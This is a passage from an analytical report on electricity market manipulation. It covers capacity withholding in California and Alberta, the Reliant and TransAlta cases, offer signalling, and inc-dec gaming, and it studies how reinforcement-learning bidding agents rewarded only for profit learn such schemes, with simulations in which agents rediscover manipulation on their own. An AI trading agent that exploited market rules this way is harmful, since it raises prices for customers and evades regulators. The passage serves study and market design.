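Operators can close a loophole by changing a rule, but withholding is harder to prevent that way. It can work in any auction that pays every seller the same price, because a seller that gives up some sales may earn more on the rest.

### When withholding pays

Suppose a company has 1,000 megawatts of plants that cost $30 per megawatt-hour to run, and the market price is $40. If it sells everything, it earns $10,000 an hour. If it idles 200 megawatts and the price rises to $60, it earns $30 on each of the other 800 megawatt-hours, or $24,000. Idling the 200 megawatts would increase its earnings as long as the price rose above $42.50.

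In general, a company with capacity Q that idles an amount w gains Δ × (Q − w), where Δ is the rise in price. It loses w × (p − c), where p is the original price and c is the cost of running the idled plants. The loss is smallest when the idled plant was barely profitable. If the 200 megawatts had cost $39 per megawatt-hour to run, idling them would have lost the company only $200 an hour, and a price rise of 25 cents would have made up for it.

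Shutting plants down (physical withholding) has the same effect on the price as bidding them too high to be selected in the auction (economic withholding). But a company needs an excuse to shut a plant down, such as a leaking tube, whereas economic withholding takes only a high bid.

Withholding fails if someone else fills the gap cheaply. If a rival has 200 idle megawatts that cost $41 to run, the price rises only to $41 and the company's profit falls to $8,800. Customers can have the same effect. If factories would use 200 fewer megawatts at a price of $42, the company earns $9,600, which is still less than it earned by selling everything.

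Withholding can also fail if the company has sold its power in advance. Suppose it has sold 900 megawatts at a fixed $40. After idling 200 megawatts, it can produce only 800, so it must buy the missing 100 at $60 and earns $6,000 instead of $10,000. In this example, withholding reduces profit once the company has sold more than 700 megawatts ahead. A company that has bought power in advance gains even more from a high price.

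Whether withholding pays can therefore change from hour to hour. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, Joskow and Kahn (2002) calculated what would happen if a company idled 1,500 of its 3,000 megawatts under June 2000 conditions. At high demand, this would raise the price by about $36 and be very profitable. At lower demand, it would raise the price by only $3, and the company would lose $3,000 an hour.

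### California in 2000

California's market was close to ideal for withholding. The big utilities had sold most of their gas-fired plants to five companies and had to buy their customers' power in the spot markets. Retail rates were frozen, so customers had no reason to use less when wholesale prices rose. That summer, wholesale prices were four to five times as high as in the previous two years.

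Some of the increase had innocent causes. Gas became more expensive, demand grew, and neighboring states sent less power. Plants around Los Angeles also needed permits for their nitrogen oxide emissions, and the price of a permit rose from $1 or $2 a pound in early 2000 to about $35 in late August.

Two groups of economists tried to separate these causes from market power by calculating what the price would have been if every plant had offered its power at cost. They ranked the plants by running cost, allowed for ordinary breakdowns, and took the cost of the last plant needed to meet demand as the competitive price. Joskow and Kahn used mostly public data. Their research was paid for by Southern California Edison, one of the utilities that had to buy the expensive power. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak,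 2002) used hourly data from the grid operator, CAISO, and simulated each hour 100 times with different random breakdowns.

| Month in 2000 | Actual price (dollars per megawatt-hour) | Competitive price, Joskow and Kahn | Competitive price, Borenstein and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 47 | 55–65 | 40 |
| June | 120 | 65–75 | 54 |
| July | 106 | 59–67 | 59 |
| August | 166 | 87–105 | 76 |
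| September | 115 | 74–89 | 77 |

Joskow and Kahn's ranges cover permit prices from zero to $35 a pound. The two estimates for August differ by at least $10, so the exact size of the markup is uncertain. But even the highest estimate leaves $61 of the August price unexplained.

Borenstein and colleagues calculated that spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59 percent of the increase to market power, 21 percent to higher production costs, and 20 percent to the extra profit that cheap plants would have made even in a competitive market. Their method counts anything that pushed prices above cost as market power, including confusion and bad judgment. If they had overlooked some large cost, it should also have appeared as a markup in the two winters they studied, when power was plentiful, but they found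 almost none.

They also found that the companies had probably not discovered anything new in 2000. At a given level of demand for the output of California's own gas-fired plants, markups were about as large in 2000 as in the two years before. But this demand rose from an average of 5,690 megawatts in late summer 1999 to 10,007 a year later, mostly because imports fell. As a result, a bidding strategy that had done little harm in 1999 became very expensive for buyers, even though the companies didn't have to change it.

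These comparisons don't show who withheld power, so Joskow and Kahn also looked at the plants' output. They picked 96 hours in June 2000 when the price was above roughly $95, high enough that almost every gas-fired plant should have been running. In southern California, four companies' plants could have produced 11,308 megawatts but produced 7,394. Even if these plants had supplied all the reserves that CAISO required there, almost 2,600 megawatts would have been unaccounted for. That is nearly a quarter of their capacity, whereas ordinary breakdowns would have idled about 7.5 percent.

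The exception was Duke Energy, which produced 675 of its 717 megawatts in the area. Duke had apparently sold about 90 percent of its output in advance, so it had little to gain from a higher price. This is the study's most informative result about how a profit-seeking program would behave, because the companies followed their incentives without needing an agreement with each other.

### Breakdowns, permits and scarcity

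The generators and their defenders replied that old plants had broken down under heavy use, that environmental limits had kept others idle, and that power had been scarce. The economists Scott Harvey and William Hogan developed several of these objections, and Joskow and Kahn tried to answer them in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power* (2001).

One objection was that a plant with a yearly emissions limit should save its permitted hours for the days with the highest prices, so it may be right to stay idle even when the price is well above its fuel cost. Joskow and Kahn accepted this and concentrated on June because nobody yet knew that prices would stay so high all summer. Harvey and Hogan also pointed out that a plant might not earn back the cost of starting up, and gave an example of one that lost money over a day of running. Joskow and Kahn replied that it was the only such case among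 660 in their June data.

Joskow and Kahn's figures in the table already include permit costs, which explain part of the August price but not most of it. The two economists also had what they called suggestive evidence that companies had idled cleaner plants and run dirtier ones instead. That would have raised the price of permits and given the companies a cost they could use to justify their bids.

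The generators' best explanation is breakdowns. Counting only units already running in a given hour shrinks the unexplained gap in June from almost 2,600 megawatts to about 440. So most of the missing power would have come from units that were switched off, and it is impossible to tell from public data whether those units were broken.

FERC audited the plants to find out. *Audit Finds No Orchestration of Hikes* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) reported that the auditors interviewed staff, inspected sites and found no evidence of outages "in an effort to influence prices". The companies appeared to have hurried their repairs. But the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, thought FERC had not done enough to support that conclusion. Wells (2001) explained in testimony to Congress, *Results of FERC Outage Study and Other Market Power Studies*, that plants often run with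 minor faults and that the owner decides when to fix them. Finding a leaking tube therefore confirms the fault but doesn't show why the owner shut the plant down that day.

In *A Hazard Rate Analysis of Mirant's Generating Plant Outages in California*, Harvey, Hogan and Schatzki (2005) estimated how often Mirant's plants should have failed given how hard the company was running them. The actual outage rate was significantly lower than predicted. This is good evidence in Mirant's favor, but it doesn't clear the other companies. Mirant's plants were in the north of the state, where Joskow and Kahn had been unable to establish that anyone withheld power.

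The evidence against Reliant is much more direct. On June 21 and 22, 2000, Reliant's traders offered the day-ahead auction less power than usual in order to raise the price, according to FERC's *Commission Approves $13.8 Million Settlement with Reliant Energy over Physical Withholding* (2003). In a recorded call quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Reliant Energy to Refund $13.8 Million*, a trader said, "We decided that the prices were too low on the daily market."

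Reliant had bet on rising prices, the opposite of Duke's position, and it behaved in the opposite way. In 2004 federal prosecutors charged its trading company over the episode. The Department of Justice said that a fall in prices on June 19 had left the traders facing a loss of several million dollars.

The $13.8 million went to customers who had bought power for those two days. Reliant also had to offer all its available capacity in future and pay independent engineers to check its outages for two years. A further settlement, which FERC said could total $50 million, covered allegations of physical and economic withholding.

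### TransAlta's timed repairs

TransAlta, a power company in Alberta, Canada, withheld the output of plants that really did need repairs. It owned several large coal-fired units, but the province had made it sell the rights to their output to other companies under long-term contracts. The buyers decided how much each unit should produce and sold the power, while TransAlta ran and repaired the units.

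This arrangement made withholding cheap for TransAlta. When a unit stopped, the buyer lost the sale, while TransAlta earned a higher price on the output it still sold for itself from other plants. TransAlta had to compensate the buyer if the unit's availability fell below a target, but the contracts based the payment on the average market price over 30 days. Stopping a unit in a very expensive hour therefore cost TransAlta little more than stopping it at night.

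In 2010 TransAlta's staff wrote a plan called the Portfolio Bidding Strategy, which combined economic withholding with "discretionary outages". Executives had approved it by November 18, and the first outage took place the next day. According to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *Market Surveillance Administrator allegations against TransAlta Corporation et al* (2015), TransAlta shut down units four times between November 2010 and February 2011 when demand was high, although each time it could have waited until demand was lower.

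TransAlta argued that timing repairs to suit its portfolio was lawful and consistent with what Alberta's market monitor had told it. The Alberta Utilities Commission disagreed, finding that TransAlta had moved prices away from a competitive outcome and prevented the buyers of the power from responding competitively. The commission treated the violations as strict liability offenses, so the monitor did not need to prove intent, although TransAlta could have escaped liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Such a rule would be much easier to apply to conduct by software than the American requirement of a culpable state of mind.

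TransAlta agreed to pay about 56 million Canadian dollars. According to the Alberta Utilities Commission's *AUC approves $56 million TransAlta market manipulation settlement* (2015), the payment consisted of $26.9 million in profits, a $25 million penalty and $4.3 million for the investigation and hearing. The settlement also covered a separate offense, in which TransAlta had let an employee trade while holding unpublished information about outages.

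Without the written plan, the investigators in the TransAlta case would have seen only a few repairs to aging coal plants at inconvenient times, which is roughly what FERC's auditors saw in California. A program that only submits bids cannot copy this scheme, but one that also schedules maintenance could. At TransAlta, the same employees set the company's offers and advised on when to take short outages.

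### Anonymous offers that rivals could recognize

Reliant and TransAlta each acted alone. Alberta's monitor later concluded that several companies had been coordinating their prices through a public document.

Alberta's grid operator published a Historical Trading Report, which listed the prices at which companies had offered power in each hour. The report did not name the sellers, but a knowledgeable reader could often work out who they were. If only one company had a unit of a certain size, an offer of that size identified the company. *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power* (Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, 2021) describes a market of a few producers who met in the same auction every hour and knew one another's costs and plants.

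A company could also make itself recognizable on purpose. Suppose it always offers its most expensive power at prices ending in 37 cents. When rivals see offers at $400.37 and $600.37 in the report, they know which company has raised its price and by how much. If they follow, the first company will see their increases in the next report.

This kind of visibility removes one of the main obstacles to tacit collusion. A company that sells less than it expected usually can't tell whether a rival undercut it or demand was low, so it doesn't know whether to retaliate. With the report, it could find out which rivals had cut prices and respond within hours. The rivals knew this, so they had less reason to cut prices.

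Alberta's monitor had asked outside economists about the problem early on. The consulting firm CRA (2011) concluded in its report that most of the data the operator released was harmless but that a small part could increase the risk of coordination. It singled out the Historical Trading Report and two other publications, on current supply and demand and on the market price.

The monitor said that companies had manipulated the market ten times since 2011, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. It believed the report revealed the companies' "competitive intentions" and could be used to fix prices. The grid operator replied that the effect was minuscule in the long run. Both could be right, because a few very expensive hours barely change an average over several years but can still earn sellers a lot of money.

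The operator stopped publishing the hourly offers in May 2017, after almost 17 years. Companies could no longer quickly see one another's offers or use them to signal. They could still see the market price, and each could still raise it alone when demand was high, so withholding the data deals with coordination but does little about market power that a company can use by itself.

A pricing program could have read the same report and, with enough experience, learned that its profits were higher when it raised its own offers after certain others rose. It would not have needed a meeting or an understanding of what the 37 cents meant.

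### Flexibility that did not exist

In about 2024, the Austrian grid operator APG had too much power on its grid and urgently needed companies to reduce their plants' output or charge batteries. Too few had offered, so APG had to accept the last offer available, at €15,000 per megawatt-hour. *Millionenbetrug an österreichischer Strombörse* (Groll, 2026) reports that this offer set the price for all the other providers, whatever they had asked for, and that the episode cost APG about €5 million.

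APG was suspicious and reported the matter to the Austrian regulator, E-Control, which took two years to decide. E-Control concluded that the company had made the offer with abusive intent and that some of the flexibility it had described did not exist. APG had to balance the grid with help from abroad. E-Control considered the company's clean record and cooperation when it set the fine at €200,000, which was not yet final in November 2026.

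The fine is 4 percent of the €5 million extra cost. That comparison is somewhat unfair to E-Control, because much of the money presumably went to other providers who had done nothing wrong. Still, neither E-Control nor APG would name the company, and it stayed on the list of approved participants. APG passed the €5 million on to electricity customers through its grid charges.

E-Control objected to the price and also to the company offering something it could not fully deliver, which is close to what Enron did when it sold reserves it did not have.

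### When a high offer is lawful

A company that really had the flexibility might have lawfully asked for €15,000. Regulators disagree about how to treat a high offer from a plant that the market needs, partly because high prices have a legitimate function. If the price never rose above a plant's running cost, the plant would never earn back what it cost to build. In markets like Alberta's, which mainly pay plants for the energy they produce, owners depend on a limited number of expensive hours. Where plants also receive a payment for being available, regulators can be stricter about energy prices.

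Market rules also differ in what they forbid. Half of TransAlta's strategy was economic withholding, but the findings against the company concerned its outages and its use of inside information. In the United States, Wells reported that one of the economists behind the estimates for California had told the General Accounting Office that his findings did not necessarily imply anything illegal.

American grid operators often avoid the legal question by changing the offer. If a test shows that the operator can't do without a plant, the operator can replace the owner's price with an estimate of the plant's cost. In the invented grid, plant C has a cost of $50 and its only rival is closed for repairs. Its owner may ask for $1,000, but the operator's software would enter something close to $50. The owner has usually committed no offense, and gains nothing from the high offer.

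Physical withholding gets around this safeguard because there is no offer to replace, so regulators combine the safeguard with a duty to offer all available capacity, like the one Reliant accepted. An owner under this duty who falsely reports a breakdown has broken a specific rule, so the regulator no longer has to show that the owner meant to raise the price.

The treatment can also change within one market. Alberta has since introduced temporary limits on market power at the direction of a government minister, according to the Alberta Market Surveillance Administrator's *Report on interim market power mitigation measures* (2026). A program trained on older Alberta data could therefore learn bidding strategies that the province later decided to restrict.

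## Theory: which schemes a profit-maximizing learner can find

A scheme that made money for Enron or JP Morgan may be hard to find by trial and error. An agent can easily find a scheme that it can carry out alone, with one or two bids, and that yields a profit soon afterwards. The search is much harder if rivals have to cooperate, if the agent has to coordinate several unusual bids, or if the profit arrives weeks later. The agent also has no reason to repeat a trade that profits the company only through a contract the designer left out of the agent's reward.

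Economic withholding by a single plant is the easiest scheme for a learner to find. Plant C in the invented grid only had to bid $79 instead of $50, and it received its reward in the same hour. Increase-decrease gaming requires two bids, one in each market, and economists have debated at length when it is profitable.

### Gaming without market power

Hirth and Schlecht modeled a market with one price for the whole zone, followed by a redispatch market with local prices, and solved for the Nash equilibrium, in which no company could earn more by changing only its own bids. In this equilibrium, companies anticipate the redispatch market and game the zonal one. They do so even under perfect competition, when no company is big enough to move a price, and this finding is controversial.

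The earlier example, with a day-ahead price of $50 and a buy-back price of $20, shows why. Suppose no single plant can change either price. A northern plant with costs of $15 sells at $50, produces, and earns $35 per megawatt-hour. The plant with costs of $55 earns $30 by playing the game and nothing by making an honest offer. The southern plants that the grid needs can get $50 in either market, so they have no reason to undercut anyone. No plant gains by changing its offer, so the game continues.

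Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, derives the same kind of equilibrium for two points joined by a line. He makes the strong assumptions that producers are tiny and know all costs and demand, that plants change output instantly and for free, and that demand turns out exactly as forecast. Linnenbrink (2026) writes in *The Cost of Fairness in Electricity Markets* that Hirth and Schlecht needed only a finite number of producers.

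Holmberg's result also requires that the northern plants cannot meet the whole zone's demand. If they can, their low offers also set the day-ahead price, which falls to the buy-back price and leaves no gain. In the invented grid they can, because the North has 600 megawatts of capacity and total demand is 500. Plant B could profit there only because it was large enough to choose its own buy-back price.

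Critics have replied that the game depends on market power in practice. Holmberg reports that Palovic, Brandstätt and colleagues (2021), in *Strategisches Verhalten bei marktbasiertem Redispatch*, a German review of international experience, argue that it would be a much smaller problem without local market power. British figures that Holmberg cites give this view some support. The regulator Ofgem estimated that companies using market power at the boundary between Scotland and England added £106 million to £115 million to redispatch costs, while increase-decrease gaming added £19 million to £36 million. Gaming still added to costs, so these figures are evidence about the size of the problem more than about Hirth and Schlecht's claim that it can exist.

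The dispute is partly about terminology. *The Role of Demand Flexibility in Addressing Inc-Dec Gaming in Redispatch Markets* (2025) calls the game an "inter-temporal manifestation of market power", but its model has one strategic producer that anticipates how its bids will affect both markets. Whether the game depends on moving a price matters for a learner, because a tiny plant earns the same $30 per megawatt-hour however much it sells, while a plant that has to move the buy-back price must also find the right quantity.

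Another reply is that the game is risky. *Risks and incentives for gaming in electricity redispatch markets* (Pechan, Brandstätt and colleagues) shows that its expected profit can be negative when competition is strong. *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets* (Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues, 2026) presents an equilibrium model in which companies don't know one another's costs and can't be sure where the network will be congested. Gaming was still rational in that model, and none of the seven variations tested eliminated it. So some companies in some markets would lose by playing, but neither competition nor uncertainty removes the game in general.

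The most interesting objection is that the game can become unprofitable when every plant plays it. Suppose the northern plants could cover all demand. Each earns most by offering everything it has, but if they all do so, the day-ahead price collapses and nobody gains. *Strategisches Dilemma in lokalen Redispatch Märkten* (Zobernig, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a coordination dilemma. In its example, the plants can sell up to 10 megawatts of surplus at a margin of €30 per megawatt-hour, earning nearly €300 an hour between them, provided at least one offers less than its full capacity. The paper concludes that the game matters much less in the long run, especially for investors thinking of building plants to exploit it. However, its two learning agents mostly avoided the dilemma, offering over 90 percent of the quantity that was best for them jointly.

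Linnenbrink's more general result suggests that changing the details of redispatch will not help much. If every producer can first sell at a uniform price, and some are less likely than others to be needed after redispatch, the final schedule costs more than it would in a well-designed single auction. In the redispatch market he analyzes, a producer's best first-stage bid depends only on how much its output would save the other producers on average, not on its own costs. If that average is stable, a learner has to find only one bid, rather than a different bid for each possible cost.

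None of this shows how long the search would take. *Paper on redispatching* (2021), from the Council of European Energy Regulators (CEER), warns of gaming opportunities that "rational agents will eventually exploit", but "eventually" doesn't specify a number of trials or a length of time.

### The buy-back as a learning problem

Take an agent that bids for the northern plant with costs of $55, in both markets, with total profit as its reward. Each hour stands alone, so the part of the Q-learning formula that deals with later rewards drops out. In such one-step problems the value to be learned is simply the reward, as Wolgast and Nieße (2023), in *Approximating Energy Market Clearing and Bidding With Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is:

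Q ← Q + 0.1 (r − Q)

If the reward r is $30 per megawatt-hour and the agent's estimate starts at zero, the estimate rises to $3 after one trial, $5.70 after two and about $19.50 after ten. After n trials it is 30 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so it passes $27 on the 22nd. An honest offer earns zero, so the agent prefers the buy-back after a single success, well before its estimate is accurate.

The agent still has to find the scheme by chance. Suppose it can choose among ten prices, from $10 to $100 in steps of $10, for its day-ahead offer and again for its buy-back offer. Any day-ahead offer below $50 sells, and buy-back offers of $20, $30 and $40 all succeed and leave a profit. That makes 12 profitable combinations out of 100, so an agent that bids at random one hour in ten would find one after about 83 hours on average. It can then improve from a mediocre version, such as buying back at $40, to the best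 one.

Bad luck can delay the discovery. The plant produces at a loss of $5 if the operator doesn't cut it. If this happens on the first trial, the estimate falls to −0.5, and the agent goes back to honest offers until it next explores. If the first trial succeeds, it takes five such losses in a row to push the estimate below zero. So an agent that explores only briefly could miss a game that pays well on average, and two identical agents could end up behaving differently.

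### What the reward counts

The virtual-bid scheme raises an agent's reward only if the designer counts income from the transmission right. In the earlier example, a trader with a 500-megawatt transmission right bought 50 virtual megawatts, lost $150 an hour on them and collected $1,500 more from the right. An agent scored on its virtual bids alone receives a reward of −150. Its estimate of the purchase's value falls to −15 after one trial, and because doing nothing earns zero, it stops buying. An agent scored on the whole portfolio gains $1,350, and its estimate rises to 135 after one trial and about 879 after ten.

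Companies have ordinary reasons to include the right in the reward, even though leaving it out looks like an easy safeguard. A hedge often loses money on its own, so an agent whose reward omits the risk being hedged would learn to stop hedging. By trying to measure profit properly, a designer could make it possible for the agent to learn the scheme.

The same issue affects schemes that need no financial contracts. The company in the withholding example gained by idling 200 of its 1,000 megawatts. If a separate agent bids for those 200 megawatts and is rewarded only for their profit, it loses $2,000 by idling them and gains nothing. Increase-decrease gaming also disappears if one agent handles the day-ahead market and another handles redispatch. The day-ahead agent is charged $55 for power it sells at $50, so it learns not to sell.

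Even with the right reward, the virtual-bid scheme is harder to learn than the buy-back because its profit is small relative to the random variation in the payout. Suppose the price difference between North and South typically varies by $10 from hour to hour for reasons unrelated to the purchase. The payout of the right then varies by $5,000, nearly four times the gain. The agent would need about 110 hours with the purchase and 110 without it to distinguish the gain from chance with reasonable confidence.

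Whether an agent can find a scheme also depends on how profit changes with the size of the purchase. In this example each extra megawatt raises the price slightly, so even a 10-megawatt purchase earns $294 an hour, and the agent can work its way up to the best purchase of 250 megawatts. On the invented grid, small purchases earned nothing, so an agent had no rising profits to follow toward larger ones.

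A reward can also leave out risk. Powhatan paired trades in opposite directions, so the price changes canceled and only the rebate was left. If those price changes average zero, an unpaired trade earns the same average profit per megawatt-hour as a pair. An agent that maximizes average profit would then learn to trade large volumes for the rebate but would have no reason to pair the trades. The pairing made the case look so much like fraud, but we should expect it only from an agent that is penalized for risk.

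### Profits that arrive later

Barclays' traders lost money each day on physical power and made it back on swaps. In the earlier example, they lost $900 to gain $5,000. Suppose an agent receives the $5,000 twenty trading days later and has a daily discount factor γ of 0.9. It values the gain at 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of the full amount. That is $608, less than the loss, so the agent rejects a profitable trade. With γ at 0.99, it values the gain at about $4,090 and accepts the trade. Crediting the agent each day with changes in the swap's value would remove the delay.

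Delays are worse when the scheme also has several steps. JP Morgan bid very low for the last hours of the evening so that its plants would be running at midnight, then bid $999 while they slowed down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evening bid loses $1,000 and the bid after midnight earns $10,000, but only if the plant is running. On the first night, the agent lowers its estimate for the evening bid to −100. If it also happens to try the bid after midnight, it raises its estimate for that bid to 1,000.

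Each time the agent repeats the sequence, Q-learning passes value back from the midnight bid to the evening bid. With no discounting, the estimated value of the evening bid is −90 after the second night and turns positive only on the third. Until then the agent expects the evening bid to lose money, so it repeats the bid only when it explores. Each further losing step before the payoff adds another step that the agent at first repeats only when it explores.

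### Why collusion is harder

A company can profit from any of these schemes without its rivals changing their behavior, but tacit collusion requires the rivals to change theirs too, and each company is constantly tempted to undercut the others. When C and D both ask for $150 in the invented grid, C could almost double its profit for an hour by asking for $149, so an agent that cares only about the present hour will do so.

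Repeated-game theory, the study of rivals who meet again and again, explains what can hold C back. Let S be the profit from sharing the market at the high price, U the profit from undercutting, and P the profit in every hour after the rival retaliates. Staying at the high price is worthwhile if:

γ ≥ (U − S) / (U − P)

For C, S is $7,500, U is $14,850 and P is $4,350, which gives the threshold of 0.7 mentioned earlier. D has higher costs and would earn nothing in a price war, so its threshold is only about 0.49. C, the low-cost plant, is more likely to break the arrangement because it would still earn a profit in a price war.

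The threat must also be credible. This one is, because once C asks for $79, D can do no better than ask for its own cost of $80. There also can't be a known last round. If there were, nobody could punish undercutting in the final hour, so both would undercut then. That would remove the reason to hold back in the hour before, and so on back to the first hour. This condition is easy to meet because electricity auctions have no scheduled end.

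Rivals also have to notice the undercutting quickly. If D took 24 hours to notice, C would earn a full day of extra profit, and the hourly discount factor would have to be at least 0.985. This is why Alberta's nearly immediate reports of everyone's offers mattered. High prices are also harder to sustain with more companies. If n identical companies share the sales and earn nothing in a price war, γ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two companies and 0.9 for ten.

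These conditions make collusion possible but do not guarantee it. C at $79 and D at $80 is still an equilibrium even when γ is high, and the theory does not predict which outcome will occur. Learners also cannot retaliate unless they remember what the rival did. If each agent observes both prices from the previous hour and can choose any whole dollar from $50 to $150, it has 10,201 states with 101 actions each, or just over a million values to estimate. In a market that clears once an hour, trying every action once in every state would take almost 118 years. With only ten price levels, there are 1,000 values, and trying each once would take about six weeks.

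The rival is learning too, so an action that was profitable last week may not be today. Wolgast and Nieße describe guaranteed convergence to a Nash equilibrium as an unsolved problem when several agents learn at once. If prices are high in an experiment, the agents may therefore have learned to punish undercutting, or they may not have learned to undercut yet.

### A predicted order of difficulty

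For reinforcement-learning agents that start from nothing, these arguments suggest the following order, from easiest to hardest.

| Scheme | Who must act | When the profit arrives | What the agent has to find | What the reward must include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic withholding by one plant | One company | Same hour | One high offer | The plant's profit |
| Increase-decrease gaming | One company | After redispatch | A bid in each market | Both markets |
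| Withholding across several plants | One company | Same hour | Which plant to idle, and when | All the company's plants |
| Virtual bids with a transmission right | One company | After the auctions | A losing purchase at the right place | The right's payout |
| Make-whole schemes over several hours | One company | Up to a day later | Several bids in sequence | Make-whole payments |
| Baseline inflation | One company | Weeks or months later | Costly behavior on the few days that count | Later demand-response payments |
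| Tacit collusion | All the main rivals | Only if the high price lasts | High offers and a response to undercutting | Future profits, lightly discounted |

The predictions at the top and bottom of the table are the firmest. Agents with market power should learn to withhold in almost any experiment, and increase-decrease gaming should appear whenever one agent bids in both markets and congestion is predictable. Collusion backed by retaliation should appear only with few rivals, memory of past prices and a high γ. The order of the middle rows could easily change. A make-whole scheme that takes one strange bid is easier to find than a virtual-bid scheme with a noisy payoff, and baseline inflation would rank much higher if the baseline reset every day.

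Theory cannot show whether a company would pay for the search. A 100-megawatt plant that normally earns $20 per megawatt-hour would lose $876,000 a year in earnings if its agent bid at random one hour in ten and half of those bids priced the plant out of the market. Most companies would train the agent in a simulator instead, where it can only find the loopholes that the simulator reproduces.

We also can't tell from an equilibrium exactly where learners will end up. In *Nonconvex Game and Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets*, Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025) compared learning agents with exactly calculated equilibria in a balancing services market. The agents needed pretraining, and the bids they settled on led to lower market costs than the calculated equilibria.

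The physical limits of real equipment further narrow the choice of schemes. The plants in Holmberg's model adjust instantly, but many real ones need hours to start. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, 2025) models a company that charges electric cars and overstates its planned consumption so that the grid operator will pay it to cut back. To avoid detection, the company has to submit a charging plan that the cars could carry out, which limits how much it can overstate and in which hours.

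Finally, the rules can change while the agent is learning. CAISO banned Enron's canceled exports after three profitable days, and an operator that sees redispatch costs climbing can cap prices or select bids partly at random. An agent that has learned a scheme may also be slow to give it up. If the operator stopped cutting the northern plant after those 22 successful trials, the agent would make 18 losing sales before its estimate fell below zero.

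## Simulations of agents exploiting market rules

Agents rewarded only for profit have learned increase-decrease gaming in several simulated markets and learned to raise prices in others. But their designers chose which markets the agents could enter, which bids they could make and sometimes the order in which they learned, so some agents had much less left to discover than others.

### Increase-decrease gaming on a six-point grid

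In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to sell power on a model grid with six points and two zones. The agent bid in a day-ahead auction and then in redispatch. Sarfati and Holmberg had already calculated an equilibrium for these two markets, which served as the experiment's target.

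The agents in the earlier examples chose from short menus of prices. This one used an algorithm called TD3, which can choose any price and quantity within set limits. One neural network, the actor, turns what the agent observes into a bid. Two others, the critics, each estimate the total profit that will follow from that bid. TD3 moves both estimates toward the target

y = r + γ · min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

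where r is the profit just earned, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the critics' estimates for the next bid a′ in the next state s′. TD3 takes the lower of the two because a single critic tends to overestimate. It also adjusts the actor toward bids that the critics rate highly, but only half as often as it updates the critics, so that their estimates have time to settle. The agent explores because TD3 adds random noise to its bids.

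Sarfati and Holmberg's calculation fixed the quantities, so Zobernig and colleagues restricted the agent's choices to match. The agent trained on the same simulated day 1,000 times. It found the same strategy as the calculation and earned 99.8 percent of the calculated profit, most of it from increase-decrease gaming.

The agent rediscovered the manipulation without being shown it or rewarded for causing congestion. The problem was easy, though, because the agent faced the same simulated day every time and had only two markets to connect. It also needed a simulator, since 1,000 tries at a real daily auction would take almost three years.

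### What the staged training contributed

Zobernig and colleagues then added two markets for balancing, the last-minute matching of supply and demand. The operator pays companies to keep capacity ready in one, and for the energy it calls on in the other. The agent went through four markets a day: balancing capacity, day-ahead, redispatch and balancing energy. Demand, prices and weather came from Austrian data for 2022 and 2023. The agent received its own capacity, weather forecasts and the last three days' prices, and chose prices and quantities for its bids.

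This agent learned in three stages. It had access to only the day-ahead and balancing markets in the first stage, only the day-ahead market and redispatch in the second, and all four markets in the third. A comparison agent that trained on all four markets from the start, for the same total number of steps, earned considerably less.

The staged agent made more money in the second stage than in the first, because it had local market power there and could play the increase-decrease game. In the third stage it combined what it had learned. When changes in demand or renewable output threatened to make the game less profitable, it sold balancing services instead.

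Zobernig and colleagues attribute the comparison agent's poor result to the standard training method, which assumes that each state depends only on the one just before it. In these markets, however, capacity that the agent sells in the first is no longer available in the third. The agent ended up with a compromise strategy that suited all the markets moderately well and exploited none of them fully. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler one. Four markets at once offer far more combinations of bids than two, and the comparison agent had to search all of them with the same 26,880 training steps.

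The second stage steered the agent by confining it to the two markets between which companies play the game, so it didn't have to work out which two of the four to connect. It's unclear how much this mattered, because Zobernig and colleagues report that the comparison agent earned less, not that it failed to find the game. The two-market agent found the game without any stages.

The way the agent's bids were rewarded may also have encouraged the game. Each bid's reward included the discounted profits from later markets on the same day, which is reasonable because a company cares about its total profit. But the algorithm as printed then adds an estimate of future value that already contains those profits, so a day-ahead bid gets credit for redispatch profit twice. Ignoring discounting, a bid that lost €20 in the day-ahead market and gained €15 in redispatch would look like a gain of €10 instead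 of a loss of €5. If the code follows the printed version, it favored sacrificing day-ahead profit for redispatch profit, as the game requires. The near-perfect match in the two-market test suggests that the double counting did little harm there.

In a final variant, the operator could also use the reserved balancing capacity for redispatch. The agent earned slightly less and bid more cautiously, even though the change should have given it more opportunities. Zobernig and colleagues think the agent found it harder to link results to particular bids. That fits the theory that noise prevents a learner from discovering a scheme even when it is still profitable.

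### Local flexibility markets

Increase-decrease gaming can also arise in the local grids that deliver power to homes. Some local grid operators pay aggregators, companies that manage many customers' devices, to change the devices' consumption or output when a line is about to overload. Van der Holst and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that agents learned this strategy in such markets without knowing others' network or cost data.

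*Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues, 2025) simulates ten aggregators on an 11-point grid. They first trade in a local day-ahead market, then sell flexibility to the grid operator. A balancing market settles any deviation from the day-ahead schedule. Each aggregator has one agent for the day-ahead market and another for the other two.

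The designers built much of the strategy into the simulation. In the first market, an agent chooses only what share of its available generation to offer, so withholding is its only way to be strategic. An aggregator that withholds cheap generation has to import more power, which can overload lines or disturb the voltage. The operator then pays the aggregator to produce what it had held back.

The agent still chose whether to withhold, and the experiment has a good control for that choice. The first agent received only the profit from the first market in one version and the aggregator's total profit in the other. The table gives averages over 12 test weeks for the aggregator that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely, a large one chosen for its potential market power.

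| Reward of the first agent | First-market result compared with honest bidding (euros a week) | Later result (euros a week) |
| --- | --- | --- |
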